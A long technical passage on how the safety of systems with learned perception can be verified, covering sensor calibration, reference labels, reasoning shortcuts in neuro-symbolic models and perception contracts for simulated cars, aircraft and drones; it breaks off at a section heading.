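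### A temperature probe and a pedestrian detector

Nobody can test a thermometer at every temperature, so something else must justify an error bound that covers all of them. Consider a common type of probe, a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Between 0 and 100 °C its resistance in ohms closely follows the formula

R(t) = 100 × (1 + 0.0039083 t − 0.0000005775 t²).

To *calibrate* the probe, a technician compares its readings with known temperatures. Suppose she does this only at 0 °C and 100 °C, and the software draws a straight line between the two results. The real curve bends slightly away from the line. If the second derivative of a curve never exceeds K in size, a straight line between two of its points a distance d apart is off by at most

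K d² / 8.

Here K is 0.0001155 and d is 100, so the line is off by at most 0.144 ohms, or less than 0.4 °C. This bound covers every temperature between the two points, including those the technician never tested. Calibrating every ten degrees would make the bound a hundred times smaller.

We can use two measurements to infer how the sensor behaves at 50 °C only because a physical law relates platinum's resistance to its temperature. The law is empirical, and individual wires depart from it a little, but physicists understand why the resistance rises with temperature, and many laboratories have measured it.

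No comparable law connects a person in the road with the output "pedestrian". Suppose a developer photographs a man at 20 metres and at 21 metres, and the detector finds him both times. She has no value for K, so she can't work out whether it would also find him at 20.5 metres. A proof about how the network responds to changed pixels would not give her one, because K also depends on how the pixels change as the man moves.

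A detector is also harder to test across its range of inputs, because street scenes differ in many ways, while the probe's reading depends mainly on one quantity. Nobody knows whether twenty variables, such as distance, clothing and the height of the sun, would be enough to describe those differences. Even with twenty, testing every combination of ten levels of each would require 10²⁰ photographs, which would take about three trillion years at one per second.

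Temperature also has an agreed definition, so people can settle a dispute about a reading with a better thermometer. "Pedestrian" has no such definition, so people can still disagree about who counts as one, however good the camera is.

Engineers can list nearly all the ways a probe fails. Damp may get into its casing, its wire may be under strain, the measuring current may warm the probe, or it may make poor contact with the tank. Engineers can study each effect separately, and software can recognise a snapped wire by its extreme reading. A list for the detector might include glare, rain and dark clothing, but it may not include a man carrying a sheet of plywood. When the detector misses him, it outputs "clear", as it does for an empty road.

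### Testing the link by experiment

*Abstraction/representation theory* treats the link between physical and abstract states as something for experiments to establish. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, use a square much like Hoare's, with a physical device in place of the concrete data. Let p be the device's physical state, H its physical evolution, R the relation that gives the abstract description of a physical state, and C the abstract operation. The two routes through the square should agree:

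C(R(p)) ≈ R(H(p)).

The first route is to describe the device and calculate what should happen, and the second is to let the device run and then describe the result. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) applies the theory to control systems and requires the two results to agree within a tolerance ε.

H is whatever the physical device does, so experimenters compare the two routes on cases they can check, and come to trust the theory that connects the device to its description. They can then use the device to find answers they do not know. In the example from Horsman and colleagues, a user encodes the binary numbers 01 and 10 in the physical state of an adding machine, lets it run, and decodes the final state as 11. Confidence in the answer depends on confidence in the theory of the computer (*Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, 2015).

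For the adder, that theory concerns currents and voltages and applies to every pair of inputs, so a few successful tests also support the untested cases. The theory of the platinum wire does the same for the probe. There is also a good theory of the detector's processor as a machine that multiplies and adds, and experiments can confirm that it evaluates h correctly. But nobody has a theory that predicts, from a description of a street, whether h will output "pedestrian". Experimenters can still compare the detector's outputs with what was there. Each success supports its outputs in similar scenes, but nobody can say exactly which scenes are similar enough.

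### A difference of kind or of degree

The best argument that learned detectors and calibrated sensors differ only in degree is that each of these contrasts is itself a matter of degree. Pulse oximeters are ordinary sensors that share some of the detector's problems. They estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a fingertip, using a curve that manufacturers fit to measurements on volunteers, and they tend to read too high on people with dark skin. TaxiNet falls between the probe and the pedestrian detector, because distance from a centre line is clearly defined and perspective geometry gives part of a law relating the image to that distance. Good physics did not protect the station at Thule from a condition nobody had listed. Smith acknowledged that some domains, such as the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, are much easier to model than others. Probes drift with age,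 so their calibration is also a prediction about how they will behave later.

The best argument that a learned detector differs in kind from a calibrated sensor is that the evidence for each supports a different sort of claim. Calibration and a physical law together support a bound that holds for every temperature in a range, under stated conditions, which is the form IN requires. Tests of a detector support an error rate, with a stated confidence, for scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. More tests would make that rate more precise but could not establish a claim about every scene.

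The objector is right that neither premise has a proof, so anyone who rejects cameras for that reason alone must also reject thermometers. But engineers can deduce a bound on a thermometer's error in untested cases from the tested cases and a well-supported law, which they cannot do for a pedestrian detector. The evidence therefore supports a different kind of conclusion about each, although many real devices fall between the two.

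Learning alone does not cause this difference. Suppose an engineer trained a small network to convert the resistance of a platinum wire into a temperature. A verifier could bound the network's error against the known formula over the whole range, and the network's output would then be about as trustworthy as an ordinary probe's.

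## What decides whether a symbol is correct

A verifier can check the network that reads a platinum wire because a formula gives the correct temperature for every resistance. Pedestrian detection has no such formula, so testing a detector requires another source of correct answers. The answer treated as correct for a scene is its *reference value*, which engineers often call ground truth. A detector's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the reference values. A larger test measures this rate more precisely but does not correct for wrong reference values. Testing a perception contract also requires reference values, because checking that an output lies in M(s) requires knowing s.

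### Human labels and human performance

People usually decide which symbol is correct by looking at each picture and choosing a label. This suits a word like "pedestrian", whose meaning depends on how people use it. A written rule can settle whether a cyclist pushing her bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and labellers can then apply the rule to thousands of pictures.

But labellers make mistakes, and a network can learn them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained networks on dashcam scenes that came with 21 yes-or-no labels each. In many scenes, the labellers had marked the conditions for turning left as absent when they were present, and every version of the main network learned to report them as absent. A test against the same labels would count those reports as correct.

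A labeller also sees only the picture. If she mistakes the life-size photograph of the woman for a real person, she writes "person", and if a man in the dark doesn't show up in the picture, she writes "clear". Her labels can therefore show whether h classifies images as people do, but not what g left out.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used people in another way, to decide how far a picture may deteriorate before a network's mistakes become excusable. They took clear photographs and applied eight kinds of digital change, including frost, blur and noise. They measured the visible damage as

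Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF is an existing estimate of how much visual information survives the change. They set Δ to 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the picture.

Hu and colleagues then recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them pictures for a fifth of a second each, and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". For each kind of change, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and gathered five answers per picture. They looked for the value of Δ at which people's answers became significantly worse. With frost, people stayed as accurate as before up to Δ = 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. These limits hold only for similar pictures. For a collection of much smaller images, both limits were 0.61.

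The limits turn into two requirements that a computer can check. *Correctness-preservation* requires, for frost, that

accuracy(pictures with Δ ≤ 0.84) ≥ accuracy(original pictures).

*Prediction-preservation* requires the network's answers before and after the change to agree as often when Δ ≤ 0.91 as when the change is very slight. Checking this needs no labels.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some clearly fell short. On the small images, changes in contrast cut one network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. For others, the failure may be due more to the size of the test than to the network. Noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A network passes only if the estimated drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most zero. With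 that spread, a network would have to score one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which ResNet50 could not do because it already got 99.5% of the clean ones right.

Both requirements compare a network only with itself, so a network that answers "car" to every picture meets them, apart from sampling error. Hu and colleagues present them as requirements on reliability, which they call one aspect of correctness. Human performance can also be too low a standard for a car. People overlook pedestrians at night, and under this kind of requirement the network need not work in conditions where people begin to fail.

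### Instruments and simulators

People are poor judges of whether an aircraft is 1.2 or 1.5 metres from a line. For such quantities an engineer can use a more accurate instrument, for example a precise satellite receiver. If the instrument is never off by more than r, and the network never differs from the instrument by more than d, then the network's error is at most

d + r.

A receiver accurate to two centimetres adds little error when the two readings differ by half a metre, but both readings must refer to the same moment. If an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second at an angle of 5 degrees to the centre line, its distance from the line changes by almost nine centimetres in a tenth of a second.

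The bound r rests on calibration and physics, as the thermometer's does, so the instrument's reading is the best-supported reference value available for a real scene. But it exists only for things that instruments measure, and only for the moments when they were measured. Even with lidar and a thermal camera, someone has to decide which combinations of shape and heat count as a pedestrian.

A simulator needs no instrument to measure an aircraft's position, because the program placed the aircraft itself. The stored position is therefore exact and r is zero, and the simulator can supply a million scenes overnight. However, the stored state is exact only for the simulated scene, and the simulated pictures may not resemble real ones. For "pedestrian", the stored label also depends on human judgment, because a developer attached it to a three-dimensional figure and the simulator applies that label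 in every scene.

A reference value taken from stored state can also be impossible to infer from the image. Suppose the simulator places a pedestrian wholly behind a parked lorry. The reference value is "pedestrian", but the image is the same as it would be without her, so no network can be right in both scenes. As part of defining Acc(s), developers therefore have to decide how much of a pedestrian must be visible before the detector has to report one.

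### A specification that contains a network

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network supply the reference value. They wanted to verify that a driving network f brakes whenever a stop sign appears, and agreed with earlier researchers that nobody can define "stop sign" in pixels. So they proposed training a separate network g_spec to detect stop signs and proving, for every image x,

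if g_spec(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The original paper calls g_spec a *specification network* and writes it as g, which here already denotes image formation. Both networks are just arithmetic, so a verifier can write every neuron of both as a constraint and use a solver to search for an image on which g_spec outputs "yes" and f does not brake. If no such image exists, the property holds for every possible image.

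Let S be the set of images that really show a stop sign, G the set on which g_spec outputs "yes", and F the set on which f brakes. Such a proof establishes G ⊆ F, but a passenger cares about S ⊆ F. The second follows from the first only if S ⊆ G, meaning that g_spec detects every stop sign. This is the same soundness condition, applied to the specification network instead of the driving network.

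If g_spec detects stop signs that aren't there, f must brake more often than necessary, which makes the property harder to prove but doesn't weaken the conclusion. However, the proof doesn't cover any signs that g_spec misses. If g_spec never detects a sign, the property is true of every f, so a verifier should at least confirm that g_spec detects some real stop signs.

A miss matters most when both networks make it. If f and g_spec learned from the same photographs and neither has seen a sign half covered in snow, the proof can succeed and the car can still drive past the sign. Xie and colleagues therefore say that the specification network must learn from different data and preferably have a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. An official network would settle which g_spec everyone must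 use. An agency could also test it more thoroughly than one manufacturer, but S ⊆ G would remain an empirical claim.

The experiments used very small networks. For ten classes of German traffic signs, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, Xie and colleagues proved in every case that f outputs the class whenever the specification network recognises it. They suspect the low resolution made this possible. For handwritten digits, every run that finished produced a counterexample, an image on which the two networks disagree. The solver can't determine which network is wrong, so a person has to look at the image.

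Many counterexamples to such properties are images that look like static. To exclude them, Xie and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input, and required correct behaviour only on images it reproduces well. The counterexamples then looked like digits. This is a practical answer to the complaint in *CAMUS* that nobody can describe which images make sense, but it makes the specification depend on a second learned network. If the autoencoder reproduces a real street scene badly, the property no longer requires correct behaviour on that scene.

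### Symbols defined by what a robot can do

Labels, instruments and specification networks are all meant to record what is in the scene. Robot planning suggests another standard, by which a symbol is good enough if the plans that use it work. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that combine learning with planning, gives the example of a robot that must bring a red book from a table to a sofa. The planner describes each skill by its conditions and effects. Picking up the book might require a free gripper and a book within reach, and its effect is that the robot is holding the book. The planner looks for a sequence in which each skill brings about the conditions for the next.

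The symbols can take their meaning from these conditions. For a skill o, let Pre(o) be the set of physical states from which o always succeeds, and let Next(o, X) be the set of states in which o may end if it starts somewhere in X. Running o₁ and then o₂ is certain to succeed from every state in X exactly when

X ⊆ Pre(o₁) and Next(o₁, X) ⊆ Pre(o₂).

The same step extends the condition to plans of any length. A planner can therefore decide whether any sequence of these skills is certain to succeed if it has symbols for all these sets and can tell when one set lies inside another. It needs no other facts about the scene. "Within reach" means "in Pre(pick up)", so nobody has to define it in centimetres, and the robot can test it by reaching.

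The argument assumes that the symbols match the sets exactly and that the skills do not change. A robot that learns Pre(o) from a few hundred attempts has only an estimate of it. With a new gripper, "within reach" covers different states. The robot also has to know that it is starting in X, and if it learns this from a camera, it depends on h and g like any other system. More generally, Quartey points out that capability alone does not establish that a robot's internal representation still corresponds to reality.

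The standard also needs a definition of success. A car's skill of driving to the next junction has not succeeded if the car hit someone on the way, so whoever records the successes must already be able to recognise a person. (A requirement about distance to any object avoids the word "person", but then the proof needs a bound on how wrong perception can be.)

### Right sums from wrong symbols

Success at a task, such as carrying out a plan, can be very weak evidence that the symbols used are correct. Researchers have studied this in *neuro-symbolic predictors*, in which a network turns an image into symbols and a fixed logical rule turns the symbols into an answer. Developers usually train these systems on the answers alone, because labelling every symbol is expensive. A system can then learn to reach the right answers through the wrong symbols, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

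*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of this research, describes a network that reads handwritten digits and a rule that adds them. The training set has two examples, images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. The network reads each digit separately and could learn either row of readings below.

| Handwritten digit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
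|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the system computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both sums are right, although it has misread all four digits. If someone then asks it to add 2 and 5, it answers 10.

There are many such shortcuts. Write r(d) for the network's reading of the digit d. Training requires only that

r(4) + r(5) = 9 and r(3) + r(2) = 5.

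With readings from 0 to 9, the first equation has ten solutions and the second has six, so 60 combinations fit the training data and 59 of them are wrong. Two more examples rule out all 59. If 5 and 5 must give 10, then r(5) = 5, so r(4) = 4 by the first equation. If 5 and 3 must give 8, then r(3) = 3, so r(2) = 2 by the second.

Another remedy is to train on a second task with the same symbols, but this can help less than expected. Four readings get both the sums and the products of the two original examples right, although the overview claims that only the correct one does. For example, a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets them right, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect addition or multiplication. Also training the system to say which digit is larger would leave only the correct reading.

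The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives the general rule. Let β be the rule that turns symbols into answers, and let r now assign to each true combination of symbols c the combination that the network reports. Training on answers cannot tell r from the correct reading if

β(r(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data.

The number of solutions, including the correct one, is the number of functions r that satisfy this condition. If there is only one, perfect answers imply correct symbols. But the theorem assumes that g is invertible, so that an image determines its symbols. The example of the woman and her photograph violates that assumption, and nobody can prove that it holds for a real camera.

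More data does not always bring the count down to one. Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light:

pedestrian or red light ⇔ stop.

A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still gives the right command in every possible scene, so no test of the commands, however large, can reveal the swap. The swap leads to wrong commands when the rule changes. In an example that both papers use, the developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance then drives on when there are people in the road.

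Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in trained systems too. They trained three kinds of predictor on sums of two digits, with all possible pairs in the training data, and kept the models that had learned the task almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these models, depending on the method, had learned a shortcut. When they forced the network to read each digit separately, none did. This is because a pair of equal digits then requires r(d) + r(d) = 2d, where r(d) is the value the network assigns to digit d, so r(d) must equal d.

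They then kept the separate reading but used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts both missed and false detections. Two of the three methods scored 98 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits. On the dashcam scenes, where the system had to choose among four actions, one method scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the symbols. When they also trained it on symbol labels, the symbols improved to 60.5 and the actions fell slightly, to 68.2. Someone who chose between these two versions by their driving decisions would pick the one with the worse symbols. (The symbol scores use the same annotations that were wrong about turning left, so they are not exact either.)

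A shortcut changes what a verifier's theorem is about. If the network has swapped its symbols for pedestrians and red lights, a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" is a proof that it always stops for red lights. The formula and the proof look the same with or without the swap. The overview warns of this for specifications like those of Xie and colleagues, in which a trained network defines the terms.

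Developers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a search for another assignment of symbols that satisfies all the training constraints. In its example with four digits, swapping 1 and 2 satisfies every addition constraint, and the paper traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Developers can also train several networks and compare their symbols. If two networks give perfect answers but disagree about the symbols, at least one has a shortcut, though networks that agree may still share one.

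*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) attributes shortcuts to training that uses answers as a proxy for the true symbols, which it cannot access. It proposes tying each symbol to a few labelled examples, called prototypes, and having the network assign symbols by similarity to them. Marconato and colleagues report in the overview that this approach can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every symbol in the data, provided that the images of each symbol form a separate cluster. They also report that neither prototypes nor full labels removed every shortcut on the dashcam scenes. Both remedies rely on people to supply the reference values, so task success can reduce the number of labels a developer needs but cannot replace them in cases like the pedestrian and the red light.

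### Asking a vision-language model

A newer way to obtain symbols is to question a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large collections of images and text. The model can answer a question such as "Is there a pedestrian in the road?" about a new picture. Its answers can serve as the labelling function L, which maps each state to the atomic statements that hold in it. To add an atomic statement, a developer writes a new question instead of collecting data and training a new detector.

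Quartey's dissertation includes a system of this general kind. It uses large pretrained models to turn an instruction in ordinary language into explicit constraints and a map of the objects mentioned. A planner works from these, and a person can inspect them to see how the robot has interpreted the request. The dissertation also describes skills trained to predict their symbolic effects along with their movements, so that the robot can monitor its progress and replan when something goes wrong.

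Such a model learned "pedestrian" and "red light" from pictures paired with text, not from commands to stop and go, so the shortcut in the driving example has no obvious way to arise. The question also resembles one of Jackson's designations, because people can read it and argue about its wording. But Jackson expected a person to apply the designation, whereas here the model applies it, and its weights determine how it treats the cyclist pushing her bicycle. If a developer replaces the model with a newer version, every atomic statement may change meaning even though its wording stays the same.

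Checking a detector against labels from one of these models tests whether two networks agree, as with a specification network, and the two may share their mistakes. Such labels are far cheaper than human ones, but Marconato and colleagues caution in the overview that the models can get even basic concepts wrong and may add a good deal of noise to training. The models are also far larger than the networks for which Xie and colleagues could produce proofs.

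The position paper *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using vision-language models to extract symbols without the rest of the system treating those symbols as "unquestionable ground truth". It proposes that a component that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, and that it should output "unknown" when those conditions fail. The controller can then slow down on "unknown" instead of acting on a guess. But a network has to detect that the conditions have failed, and testing whether it does so requires reference values for "unknown" as well as for the other symbols.

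## Proofs that assume a bound on perception error

With good reference values, engineers can measure a network's errors on the scenes they have tested, but they can't prove anything about its errors on other scenes. They can still assume that the errors stay within some bound and prove that the whole system is safe under that assumption. The magazine Nautilus explains the idea with an unreliable speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 miles per hour below the speed limit.

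The heater program that switches off half a degree early also assumes a bound on error, but that bound comes from calibration and physics. Nobody can derive such a bound for a network that reads images, so researchers calculate how large the network's errors can be before the system becomes unsafe, and then test whether its errors stay below that limit.

### Why a contract is enough

In its general form, a perception contract is a set M(s, e) of allowed estimates for each state s and conditions e. Let move(s, z) be the state that follows s when the controller receives the estimate z. This function combines the controller's program with the vehicle's equations of motion, and engineers can write both down, unlike g. The real loop follows

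next state = move(s, h(g(s, e))).

The abstract loop replaces the camera and the network with a free choice of z from M(s, e), so the next state can be move(s, z) for any z in that set.

If h(g(s, e)) always lies in M(s, e), the abstract loop always allows the real next state. It follows by induction on the number of steps that every run of the real loop is also a run of the abstract loop, so the abstract loop over-approximates the real one.

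Now let I be a set of safe states that contains every starting state, and suppose that

move(s, z) ∈ I for every s in I, all e and every z in M(s, e).

No run of the abstract loop can then leave the set I. Since every real run is also an abstract run, the real system stays in I too. This set corresponds to the invariant in Hoare's method.

The network has to meet the contract only for states in I. When the state is in I, the contract guarantees that the estimate is in M, and every estimate in M keeps the next state in I. The system therefore never reaches the states where the network might break the contract. For example, if I contains only positions on the road, the proof holds even if the network's estimates for positions off the road are arbitrarily wrong.

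The proof never uses a definition of g. Instead, it assumes that h(g(s, e)) lies in M(s, e), which researchers call *conformance*. This assumption covers everything about light, lenses and streets that nobody can define.

### How much error a simple robot can tolerate

Suppose a robot moves along a line and is safe while its position x is within 2 metres of the centre, so I is the set of positions with |x| ≤ 2. At each step, the controller receives an estimate z of the position and moves the robot by half that distance in the opposite direction:

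x′ = x − 0.5z.

Write the estimate as z = x + w, where w is the error. Then

x′ = x − 0.5(x + w) = 0.5(x − w).

The next position is safe exactly when x − w is between −4 and 4, so the tolerable errors run from x − 4 to x + 4.

| True position x | Tolerable error w | Tolerable estimate z |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| 0 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |
| 1 | −3 to 5 | −2 to 6 |
| 2 | −2 to 6 | 0 to 8 |

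The contract that allows estimates from x − 2 to x + 2 keeps the robot safe, because errors of up to 2 metres either way are tolerable at every safe position, but it is stricter than necessary. At x = 2, an error of 6 metres to the right is harmless, because the robot reads 8, moves 4 metres left and stops at −2. An error of 3 metres to the left is unsafe, because the robot reads −1, moves further right and ends at 2.5. The tolerable error depends on the robot's position and the direction of the error, so a single accuracy figure for the network can't describe it.

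A network that always outputs zero also meets the contract, because its error is −x, which is never more than 2 metres in size. The robot never moves, so it is safe but useless. The contract permits this because it is only as strict as the safety requirement and the model of motion make it. If wind can also push the robot up to half a metre at each step, the error that is tolerable everywhere falls to 1 metre, and the constant network breaks the contract at x = 2.

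The tolerable perception error also depends on the choice of invariant. Suppose we require that the robot never move further from the centre than it already is, so that |x′| ≤ |x|. For positive x, the tolerable errors run from −x to 3x. At x = 10 cm, the estimate may be at most 10 cm too low, and at the centre no error is tolerable. No real network could meet that contract, even though a robot at the centre is in no danger.

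### Building a contract for a car

In their 2022 paper, Hsieh and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and ordinary code uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading relative to the lane. The researchers wanted contracts that people could read as well as verify, so they divided the car's possible positions and headings into a grid of cells and gave each cell a simple rule. An estimate is allowed if it lies within a certain radius of a centre point that depends on the true values.

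The algorithm finds the centre by linear regression. It uses the true values and the network's outputs on simulated images to fit a linear function that predicts the typical output, including any consistent bias. An optimizer then searches for the estimate nearest to the centre that would make the car break the invariant from some state in the cell, and sets the radius just short of it.

For the robot on a line, suppose the regression shows that the network typically overestimates by a fifth, so the centre is 1.2x. In the cell from x = 1 to x = 2, the nearest unsafe estimates are those just below 2x − 4, at a distance of

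1.2x − (2x − 4) = 4 − 0.8x.

This is smallest at x = 2, so the radius must be just under 2.4. Splitting the cell at 1.5 raises the radius in the inner half to almost 2.8, because the worst position is now in the other half. This is one reason finer grids gave better results.

The data determine only the centre of M. The safety requirement sets its radius, regardless of how widely the network's outputs scatter. The contract is therefore safe by construction, but the network may not meet it. Hsieh and colleagues call the share of outputs that fall inside M the *precision* of M.

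Finally, they inserted M into the C code for the controller and the car's motion, and ran CBMC, which checks whether C code can violate a stated condition. This check accounts for small differences between the code and the mathematics. For example, the formula for the steering angle divides by the speed, while the code uses a library function that avoids dividing by zero.

### The lane-keeping and crop-row results

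The lane-keeping study used only simulated images. They showed roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, with the car's positions and headings spread uniformly over the range under study. Each cell had at least 300 test images. In the finest grid, which had 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision was lower on coarser grids and improved when the test used only two-lane roads.

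Precision was close to zero when the car was near the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead. Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car's combined error in position and heading never increase, which leaves almost no room for mistakes when that error is near zero, just as in the robot example. When they required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared. Precision remained low in two corners of the grid, where they say the car really is in danger.

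Another test used a robot that drives between rows of crops. The rows are 76 centimetres apart, and the robot must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle and within 30 degrees of straight ahead. The images showed three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The results followed the same pattern, except that the cells with low precision formed a diagonal band. The invariant here concerned a single number that combines position and heading, which is zero along a line of states.

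Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability that the system is safe. It describes images sampled uniformly in a simulator, and nobody knows how that sample relates to the scenes a car would meet. Precision also describes single images, while the proof needs every image in a run to meet the contract. The car receives ten estimates a second. If each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the contract, all 30 estimates in a three-second run would do so only about 4% of the time. The car might well be safe in the other runs, but the proof would not cover them. (Real errors are not independent, because consecutive images look alike, so the actual figure would differ.)

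### Contracts that contain all the harmless examples

A region defined by a centre and a radius can exclude many harmless estimates. Astorga and colleagues wanted a contract that contains every harmless estimate in the training data and still provably preserves the invariant. Their method alternates between two programs. The first builds a contract as a decision tree. The second, a solver, searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the first program adds it to the examples to exclude and builds a new tree.

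One of the resulting contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing about 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. Let a be the error in the estimated distance, in metres, and b the error in the estimated heading, in radians. The contract accepts the estimate if a + b is below 0.163 and b is below 0.132 (about 7.6 degrees). If a + b is between 0.163 and 0.415, the estimate must pass a further test that involves the car's true position, and if a + b is larger, the contract rejects it. Perfect perception passes because a and b are both zero. The contract adds metres to radians, which few engineers would think of doing, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

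Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated road images, divided into 40 regions by position and heading. When they relaxed the invariant near the centre of the lane and let the speed vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, their most flexible type of contract succeeded in all 40 regions. In ten of these, some of the training images led the car to break the invariant, and the contract could include only the images that did not, so the network fails to conform in those regions. They state that the system is not safe with this network. When the car is at the edge of the road and pointing outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives the car off the road.

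They then tested the contracts on 800 new simulated runs, measuring how often a contract accepts estimates that preserve the invariant and rejects those that don't. With the relaxed invariant, the flexible contracts classified 99.9% of estimates correctly in regions where all the training images were harmless, and 88.6% in the other regions. These percentages are classification accuracies rather than conformance rates.

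One example shows why it helps to test the network against a contract instead of checking only the car's behavior. The car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The car therefore holds its course when it should steer right. At low speed this mistake does not break the invariant, so a low-speed test that checked only the car's behavior would pass. At higher speeds the mistake does break the invariant. The contract covers the whole range of speeds, so it rejects the estimate.

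The proof half of the argument also had a small gap. Because of rounding and approximation, the solver sometimes returned false counterexamples, which were estimates that the contract excluded. When it found only these, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract but acknowledged that technically they had not proved it safe.

### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

The algorithm in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reverses this order. It first makes M large enough to contain a chosen share of the network's outputs, then checks whether the loop is safe with that M. If it isn't, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, drops some of the conditions in which perception does worst, and tries again. It returns either a contract and a set of conditions in which the loop is safe under that contract, or a set of starting positions and conditions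 that it reports as a counterexample.

The method was applied to a simulated aircraft that starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The conditions e were the brightness of the scene and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that contained 92.4% of the network's outputs in the remaining conditions.

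The conditions it dropped included very dim and very bright scenes, as well as scenes of nearly normal brightness where the sun was at certain angles and glare hid the key points. In a dimmer scene, sunlight from the same angles helped. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, the aircraft always met the safety requirement, although in one it left the region calculated in the proof. Under the dropped conditions, 8 of 10 landings violated the requirement.

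In the second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in a simulated laboratory with varying fog and light. Perception was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance, and the final contract contained 72.4% of the sampled outputs. All 20 test flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed.

These results show that the method is good at finding conditions in which perception is unreliable, but they don't establish the safety theorem's premise that every output lies in M. If more than a quarter of the sampled outputs lie outside M, the premise is false for this drone and the theorem doesn't apply. The 20 successful flights are evidence that the drone is safe in the simulator, but that evidence would be just as strong without the theorem.

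A contract can also support a stronger conclusion than staying inside a safe set. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, wanted to prove that an aircraft closes in on its planned path. They used a *Lyapunov function* V, which measures how far a system is from its target. The contract must guarantee that, outside the target region,

rate of change of V ≤ −W

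for every estimate in M, where W is positive. V then keeps falling until the aircraft reaches the target region, which in this study keeps its position within 3.6 metres of the planned one. The region can't shrink to a single point for the same reason that the robot at the centre of its line could tolerate no error.

They tested the method on simulated images and on Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, and found contracts for both. According to their theorem, the algorithm always returns a Lyapunov perception contract. They define such a contract as containing the network's output in every state and under all the conditions it covers, but the algorithm fits M to contain only a chosen share of the samples. The theorem's conclusion therefore still depends on assuming full conformance.

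### The weakest assumption that is enough

All the contracts above depend partly on the network's behaviour. Păsăreanu and her colleagues, who analysed the taxiing aircraft, generate assumptions without looking at the network. According to Li and colleagues, Păsăreanu's group derives the *weakest assumption* about perception from the requirement on the whole system and from what engineers know about the other components. The group uses finite probabilistic models instead of the continuous equations used for the car and the aircraft.

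For the robot on a line, the weakest contract that keeps it within 2 metres of the centre requires the estimate to lie between 2x − 4 and 2x + 4. Any other contract that keeps it there allows only some of these estimates, so the robot may still be safe when the network breaks it. If the network breaks the weakest contract, the robot's next position will be outside the safe set.

Engineers don't need images to calculate a weakest assumption, so they could do it before anyone trains a network, and the assumption stays the same when they replace the network. But it can be very complicated. Astorga and colleagues point out that the largest set of acceptable estimates may be impossible to express in any reasonably simple logic, so they look for smaller sets that a solver can handle.

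Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed specifying the whole system instead of its perception. A solver can put this into practice by starting from a requirement such as "stay in the lane" and working out which perception errors are acceptable, so nobody has to specify what a lane looks like. Hsieh and colleagues add that a system can recover from an occasional wrong estimate, so a requirement on the whole system may be easier to meet than one that every estimate be right.

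However, this approach helps only if the system can tolerate some error. The perception systems in the studies above all estimate positions and angles, where being slightly wrong is usually harmless. A detector that chooses between "pedestrian" and "clear" can't be slightly wrong, so a proof that a car never hits anyone would still have to assume that its detector never misses anyone, or never for more than a few frames. Astorga and colleagues suggest contracts for sequences of images as future work.

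### Has the hard question only moved?

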